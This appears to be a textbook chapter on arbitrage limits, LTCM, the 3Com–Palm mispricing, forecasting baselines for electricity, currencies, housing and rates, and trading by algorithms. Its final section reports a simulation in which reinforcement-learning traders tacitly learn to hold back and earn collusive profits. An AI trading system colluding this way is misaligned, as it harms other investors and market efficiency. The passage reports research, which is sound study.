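A trader who has found a mispricing must also be able to hold the position until the price corrects. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine identical German bond futures trading at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the price gap doubles and the trade looks more attractive, but the trader must immediately pay another 5,000 marks.

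Leverage makes this more dangerous. Suppose two bonds with identical future payments trade at $98 and $100, and everyone knows that their prices will be equal in a year. A fund with $5 million buys a million of the cheaper bonds and sells short a million of the more expensive ones. It expects to make $2 million, a 40 per cent return. Its lenders require it to keep at least $3 of capital for each pair of bonds. The table ignores interest and trading costs.

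| Gap between the prices | Fund's capital | Pairs it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 at the start | $5.00 million | 1,000,000 |
| 4.5 | $2.50 million | 833,000 |
| 7.0 | $0.42 million | 139,000 |
| 0 at the end | $1.39 million | None needed |

The fund was right about the final prices but lost 72 per cent of its money because it had to close most of its position while the gap was wide. If it had started with 8 million dollars, it could have kept every pair and earned 25 per cent.

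Most such traders manage other people's money, so they are exposed to their investors as well as their lenders. Those investors cannot easily tell bad luck from bad judgement. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, an asset is certain to be worth 1 in the last of three periods. Pessimistic traders push its price down, and specialist funds with capital of 0.2 buy it. In the first period, the funds invest everything and the price is 0.90. If the pessimism then deepens, the funds lose money and their investors withdraw some of what is left.

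| Funds' capital in the second period | Price | Gain to anyone who buys and waits |
|---|---|---|
| Restored to 0.2 | 0.800 | 25% |
| Reduced by losses only | 0.771 | 30% |
| Reduced by losses and withdrawals | 0.764 | 31% |

In the last case the funds sell nearly 4 per cent of their holding, even though the gain from waiting has risen from 11 to 31 per cent. If a deeper slump is likely enough (a probability above 0.35 in this example), they keep some cash in reserve from the start, which also lowers the first price.

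Shleifer and Vishny say the problem might be milder in practice because some funds restrict withdrawals, many hold a variety of trades, and investors with fresh money could step in. But they argue that lenders can demand repayment faster than investors can withdraw, and that outsiders rarely understand a specialised market well enough to enter it in a crisis. In their model, arbitrageurs also make money on average, so it predicts occasional large mispricings rather than constant ones.

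### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), founded in 1994, bet mainly that the prices of similar securities would converge. Fleming and Liu, in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, give its returns as 20, 43, 41 and 17 per cent in its first four years. Each trade earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the end of 1997 it returned 2.7 billion dollars to its investors, leaving 4.8 billion in capital, but did not reduce its positions.

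In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on its debt. Investors everywhere rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets, and the gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened instead. According to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets, the fund lost 1.8 billion dollars that month, which was 44 per cent of its capital. The loss was about 1.4 per cent of the fund's assets, which were more than 125 billion dollars at the end of August. Those assets were 54 times the remaining capital of 2.3 billion dollars, compared with 26 times the January capital.

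LTCM's positions were too large to shrink easily, and disputes with its lenders over collateral became more frequent. On 23 September, fourteen banks and brokers put in 3.6 billion dollars in exchange for 90 per cent of the fund. They sold most of its positions in an orderly way and had their money back by the end of 1999.

The repayment suggests that many of the positions were worth more than their prices in the crisis, but it doesn't prove that LTCM had judged them correctly. Part of the fund's income was probably a reward for holding assets that are hard to sell in a panic. The fund had also assumed that its trades in different countries were largely unrelated, but they lost money together. A forecaster can reasonably expect such a gap to narrow on average, but should allow for it to widen greatly when the main traders are short of capital.

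### 3Com and Palm

A trader with plenty of capital may still be unable to correct an overpriced share, because betting against it means borrowing it first. On 2 March 2000, the network equipment maker 3Com sold about 5 per cent of its handheld computer subsidiary, Palm. It planned to give the rest to its shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they held.

Palm closed at 95.06 dollars on its first day. The Palm shares behind each 3Com share were therefore worth 1.525 × 95.06 = 144.97 dollars, but 3Com itself closed at 81.81. The implied value of everything else 3Com owned was

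81.81 − 144.97 = −63.16 dollars a share,

or about minus 22 billion dollars in total. Yet 3Com had a profitable business and more than 10 dollars a share in cash and securities. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, report that the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days. They found clearly negative values in six of eighteen similar share sales between 1996 and 2000.

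The mispricing persisted even though newspapers described it the next day. To profit from it, traders had to buy 3Com and sell borrowed Palm shares, and few Palm shares were available to borrow. Lamont and Thaler accept that most traders could not have earned the apparent profit, but they argue that the price was still wrong, because optimistic buyers paid more for Palm than they needed to.

In *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) reply that a traded Palm share was worth more than one inside 3Com because its owner could lend it to short sellers. The annual lending fee was about 25 per cent from 10 April to 9 May and about 50 per cent after that, peaking at 60 per cent. They add that the distribution might never have happened. In an earlier study of 84 companies with negative implied values, prices failed to converge in 30 per cent of cases.

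Lending fees alone barely cover the first day's gap. If the rest of 3Com was worth at least zero, a Palm share held through 3Com was worth at most 81.81 / 1.525 = 53.65 dollars. Lending income would then have to account for the remaining 44 per cent of Palm's price, and earning that much would take almost nine months at the peak fee. 3Com planned to finish distributing its Palm shares by December, nine months away, but finished in July.

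Lending also cannot explain every purchase. When an owner lends a share, the short seller sells it to someone else, so somebody must always hold Palm shares without lending them. Cherkes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that these owners may have doubted that the distribution would go ahead. Enthusiasm for Palm seems at least as plausible an explanation.

On either view, Palm's current price was a poor forecast of its future price. A lending fee works like a dividend, so it lowers the expected growth of the quoted price. With a fee of 50 per cent a year and an interest rate of 6 per cent, a risk-neutral owner would accept an expected fall of about 22 per cent over six months, from 95 dollars to 74. Palm lost 61 per cent between its first close and the eve of the distribution, while 3Com lost 17 per cent. Technology shares fell heavily that spring, so the lending fee explains only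 part of Palm's drop.

### Series outside the argument

For the series below, at least one premise of the martingale argument fails in normal times, without any temporary shortage of capital or of shares to borrow.

| Series | Premise that fails | Better baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Traders can store the product | Price at the same hour yesterday or last week |
| Seasonal commodities | Traders can move supply between dates | Futures price for the delivery month |
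| Pegged currencies | Traders set the price | The peg, plus a small chance of a large break |
| House prices | Traders can buy and sell quickly and cheaply | Average growth plus part of last year's deviation from it |
| Appraised assets | The recorded figure is a market price | Last value plus part of its last change |
| Interest rates | The series is the price of an asset | Forward rate, less an estimated risk premium |

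### Electricity and seasonal commodities

Storage limits how far a price can be expected to rise. If traders do not mind risk, and the product is in storage with room for more,

E[S(t+h) | I(t)] ≤ S(t)(1 + interest) + cost of storage.

Storage limits how much a price can be expected to rise, because traders would buy now, store the product and sell later if the expected rise exceeded the cost of storing it. There is no similar limit on an expected fall, such as the one before the harvest in Samuelson's wheat market.

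Electricity is so expensive to store that competition hardly limits predictable rises in its price. Suppose power costs 20 dollars per megawatt-hour at noon and 50 in the evening. If a battery loses 15 per cent of the energy, its owner must pay about 23.50 dollars for the power needed to deliver each megawatt-hour. If wear on the battery costs another 30 dollars, the trade loses money, and the price can rise from 20 to 50 every day without attracting competition. As batteries get cheaper, the predictable daily swing should shrink.

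Repeating the latest price would therefore be a poor baseline, since it would use the price at 3 a.m. to forecast the price at dinner time. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026), a comparison of linear models and neural networks, uses a better rule. For Tuesday to Friday it repeats the previous day's price at the same hour. For Saturday, Sunday and Monday it repeats the price at the same hour a week earlier, so that Sunday prices aren't used to forecast Monday, a working day.

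Electricity prices are far more predictable than share prices, even against sensible baselines. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) tested models on five markets. In Germany, the best model's mean absolute error was 38 per cent of a naive forecast's, compared with 40 per cent in the Nordic market and 57 per cent in Belgium. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2022) compares a linear regression and a neural network with a baseline that uses last week's price as the forecast. Both models cut the error by about 40 per cent in the largest American market and by as much as 55 per cent in Germany.

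Last week's price may be too easy a baseline to beat. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) tested a model built from many small decision trees on 24,672 quarter-hours between January and mid-September 2026, with errors measured in rupees per megawatt-hour.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree model | 397.9 | 849.1 |
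| Chronos-2, a pretrained model | 583.3 | 1,196.4 |
| Same time yesterday | 589.1 | 1,281.6 |
| Same time last week | 1,241.0 | 2,194.9 |

The decision-tree model reduced mean absolute error by 68 per cent compared with using last week's price as the forecast, but by only 32 per cent compared with using yesterday's price. Its R² against yesterday's price, which compares squared errors, was still 56 per cent, and it had the lower mean absolute error on 196 of 257 days. Chronos-2, which received only past prices, had a barely lower mean absolute error than yesterday's price.

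Electricity spot prices can follow a predictable daily pattern even when traders are careful, because power at noon and power at six are different products. The price of a contract for delivery at six tomorrow can still be a martingale until the contract expires. The same holds for wheat and natural gas, so a futures price is usually the natural baseline when the spot price has a strong seasonal pattern.

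### Pegged currencies

A central bank that pegs its currency promises to buy or sell at a fixed rate, whatever traders think the currency is worth. The rate then hardly moves for years, until the bank abandons the peg. Mexico held the peso at 12.50 to the dollar from 1954 until August 1976, then let it fall sharply. Economists use "peso problem" for any case in which prices reflect a rare event missing from the data.

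Suppose a dollar costs 10 units of a pegged currency, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will cost 14 in a year and otherwise it will still cost 10. The mean is 10.4 and the median is 10. A forecast of no change will be exactly right nine times out of ten, and its expected absolute error is 0.40, compared with 0.72 for a forecast of 10.4. But its expected squared error is 1.60, compared with 1.44 for the forecast of 10.4.

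The forecaster can't estimate that 10 per cent probability from a history in which the peg never broke, but can get a clue from interest rates. If traders are risk-neutral, deposits in the pegged currency must pay about 4 percentage points more than dollar deposits to make up for the expected loss. Dividing that gap by the 40 per cent jump gives back the probability of 10 per cent. If traders also demand a reward for risk, the true probability is lower than this calculation implies.

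Past volatility is even less useful. From 2011 the Swiss National Bank refused to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs, and for long periods the rate stayed just above that level. On 15 January 2015 the bank abandoned the limit, and the euro fell to roughly one franc within the day. A GARCH model fitted to the preceding months would have assigned such a move a probability close to zero.

### House prices and appraisals

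House prices adjust slowly because sales take months and cost several per cent of the price, every building is different, and houses are hard to sell short. In a 1989 study of four American cities, Karl Case and Robert Shiller found that a change in real house prices in one year tended to be followed the next year by a change in the same direction, a quarter to a half as large. They split each city's sales into two groups and used one group's price index to predict the other's, so random errors in a single index could not produce the result.

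If the variance is stable, a slope between a quarter and a half implies an R² of about 6 to 25 per cent for yearly changes. Suppose prices normally grow by 2 per cent a year but rose by 10 per cent this year. With a slope of 0.4, the forecast for next year is 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 per cent. Even a buyer who trusts this forecast is unlikely to make a quick profit, because the cost of buying and reselling would take most or all of the gain.

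Valuers add another source of predictability. An office building may go years without a sale, so its owner relies on appraisals, and appraisers tend to move only part of the way from the last valuation to the current evidence. Let V(t) be the true value and A(t) the appraisal:

A(t) = k V(t) + (1 − k) A(t−1).

If the true value follows a random walk, successive changes in the appraisal have a correlation of 1 − k. With k = 0.4 the correlation is 0.6, so the last change predicts 36 per cent of the variance of the next one. The appraisals are also half as volatile as the true values, which makes the building look safer than it is.

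Investors normally can't trade at appraised values, so they can't profit from this pattern. Property funds that let investors buy and sell units at appraised values are an exception. After the market falls, investors can leave such a fund at a valuation from before the fall, at the expense of those who stay.

### Interest rates

A yield describes a bond's price, but nobody can buy the yield itself. Yields can change predictably even if competition removes every easy profit from bonds.

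Suppose one-year bonds yield 2 per cent and ten-year zero-coupon bonds yield 4 per cent. An investor who holds the ten-year bond for a year earns the same 2 per cent as on the one-year bond if its yield rises to 4.22 per cent. Risk-neutral investors would therefore expect that rise, although nobody could profit from predicting it.

Short rates can be expected to move much further. If the one-year yield is 2 per cent and the two-year yield is 3 per cent, the implied rate for the second year is

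1.03² / 1.02 − 1 = 4.0 per cent.

This forward rate, which is twice the current rate, is the correct forecast if investors don't mind risk. But investors may want extra return for lending over two years, in which case the expected rate is lower than the forward rate. Eugene Fama and Robert Bliss found in 1987 that forward rates on US Treasury bonds predicted changes in the one-year rate poorly a year ahead, but considerably better over several years. For the coming months, the current rate remains a hard baseline to beat unless the central bank has clearly signalled a move.

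### Does efficiency rise and fall?

Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis proposes that a market's efficiency depends on how much competition there is for profits. Traders use rules of thumb that they learn by trial and error. Those whose rules lose money eventually leave, and successful rules attract more capital. Lo expects the market for ten-year US Treasury notes to be very efficient because many groups compete there for small profits, and the market for Italian Renaissance paintings to be less efficient because few buyers compete.

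This could produce cycles. Suppose traders can earn a total of 10 million dollars a year from a mispricing, and will stay only if they earn at least 5 per cent on their capital. With 100 million dollars of capital they earn 10 per cent, which attracts others. If newcomers look only at last year's returns, capital may overshoot to 300 million, and the return drops to 3.3 per cent. Traders then leave, perhaps too many of them, and the return rises again for those who remain.

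Lo sees such a cycle in the trades that LTCM had made. The number of hedge funds using them fell sharply after 1998 and later recovered as their performance improved. The decline of published share patterns fits the first half of the cycle. But a market of fully rational traders could produce a similar history, since Grossman and Stiglitz's model also predicts that efficiency changes with the cost of information.

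The hypothesis can be tested because, unlike the rational model, it implies that past profits and losses matter even when costs and risks are unchanged. After heavy losses drive traders out of a strategy, its returns should be unusually high for their risk, then fall as capital flows back in. A researcher could measure the capital in several strategies, state in advance how it should relate to returns, and test that prediction on later data. Lo also predicts that the reward investors require for risk will vary with their experience, so a generation that has never seen a long fall in share prices will require less. This is harder to test because there are few such generations.

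Many apparent tests are weaker. A researcher might calculate the correlation between successive monthly returns over a moving five-year window and report that it changes. With 60 observations, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, so the estimates would often vary between −0.25 and 0.25 even if returns were never predictable. Without a prediction about when efficiency should rise or fall, the hypothesis can fit almost any history.

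### Algorithmic and AI traders

Algorithmic trading could make prices more informative by lowering the cost of research, or less informative by reducing the profit from it. Brian Weller found evidence of the second effect in 2018, using nearly 55,000 quarterly observations of American companies. Where algorithms were more active, prices reflected less of the coming earnings news before its announcement. When algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher, prices contained 9 to 13 per cent less information. One likely reason is that fast algorithms detect an informed investor's orders and trade ahead of them, so the investor earns less from the research.

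Language models should affect prices mainly by making company reports and news easier to read. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao studied ChatGPT outages and found that trading volume fell during them, particularly in shares with recent news. Shares with more ChatGPT-assisted trading also had prices that were more informative about the long run. Outages happen for reasons unrelated to particular companies, so the fall in volume is good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT. The evidence that this use made prices more informative is weaker, because shares that attract such investors may differ in other ways.

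A third possibility is that AI traders compete less fiercely than people do. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested this in 2025 by simulating a market in which the informed traders were reinforcement-learning programs, which try different actions and repeat the profitable ones. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs learned to trade cautiously on their information. They earned higher profits than competitors normally would, and prices reflected less of their information.

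The programs reached this outcome in two ways. In some settings they learned that trading aggressively would provoke the others to do the same. In others they gave up aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses and never tried them enough to discover that they were profitable. The simulated market had few informed traders and unchanging rules, and the programs had a very long time to learn. In a real market, a newcomer could trade more aggressively and take the profits that the others had left.
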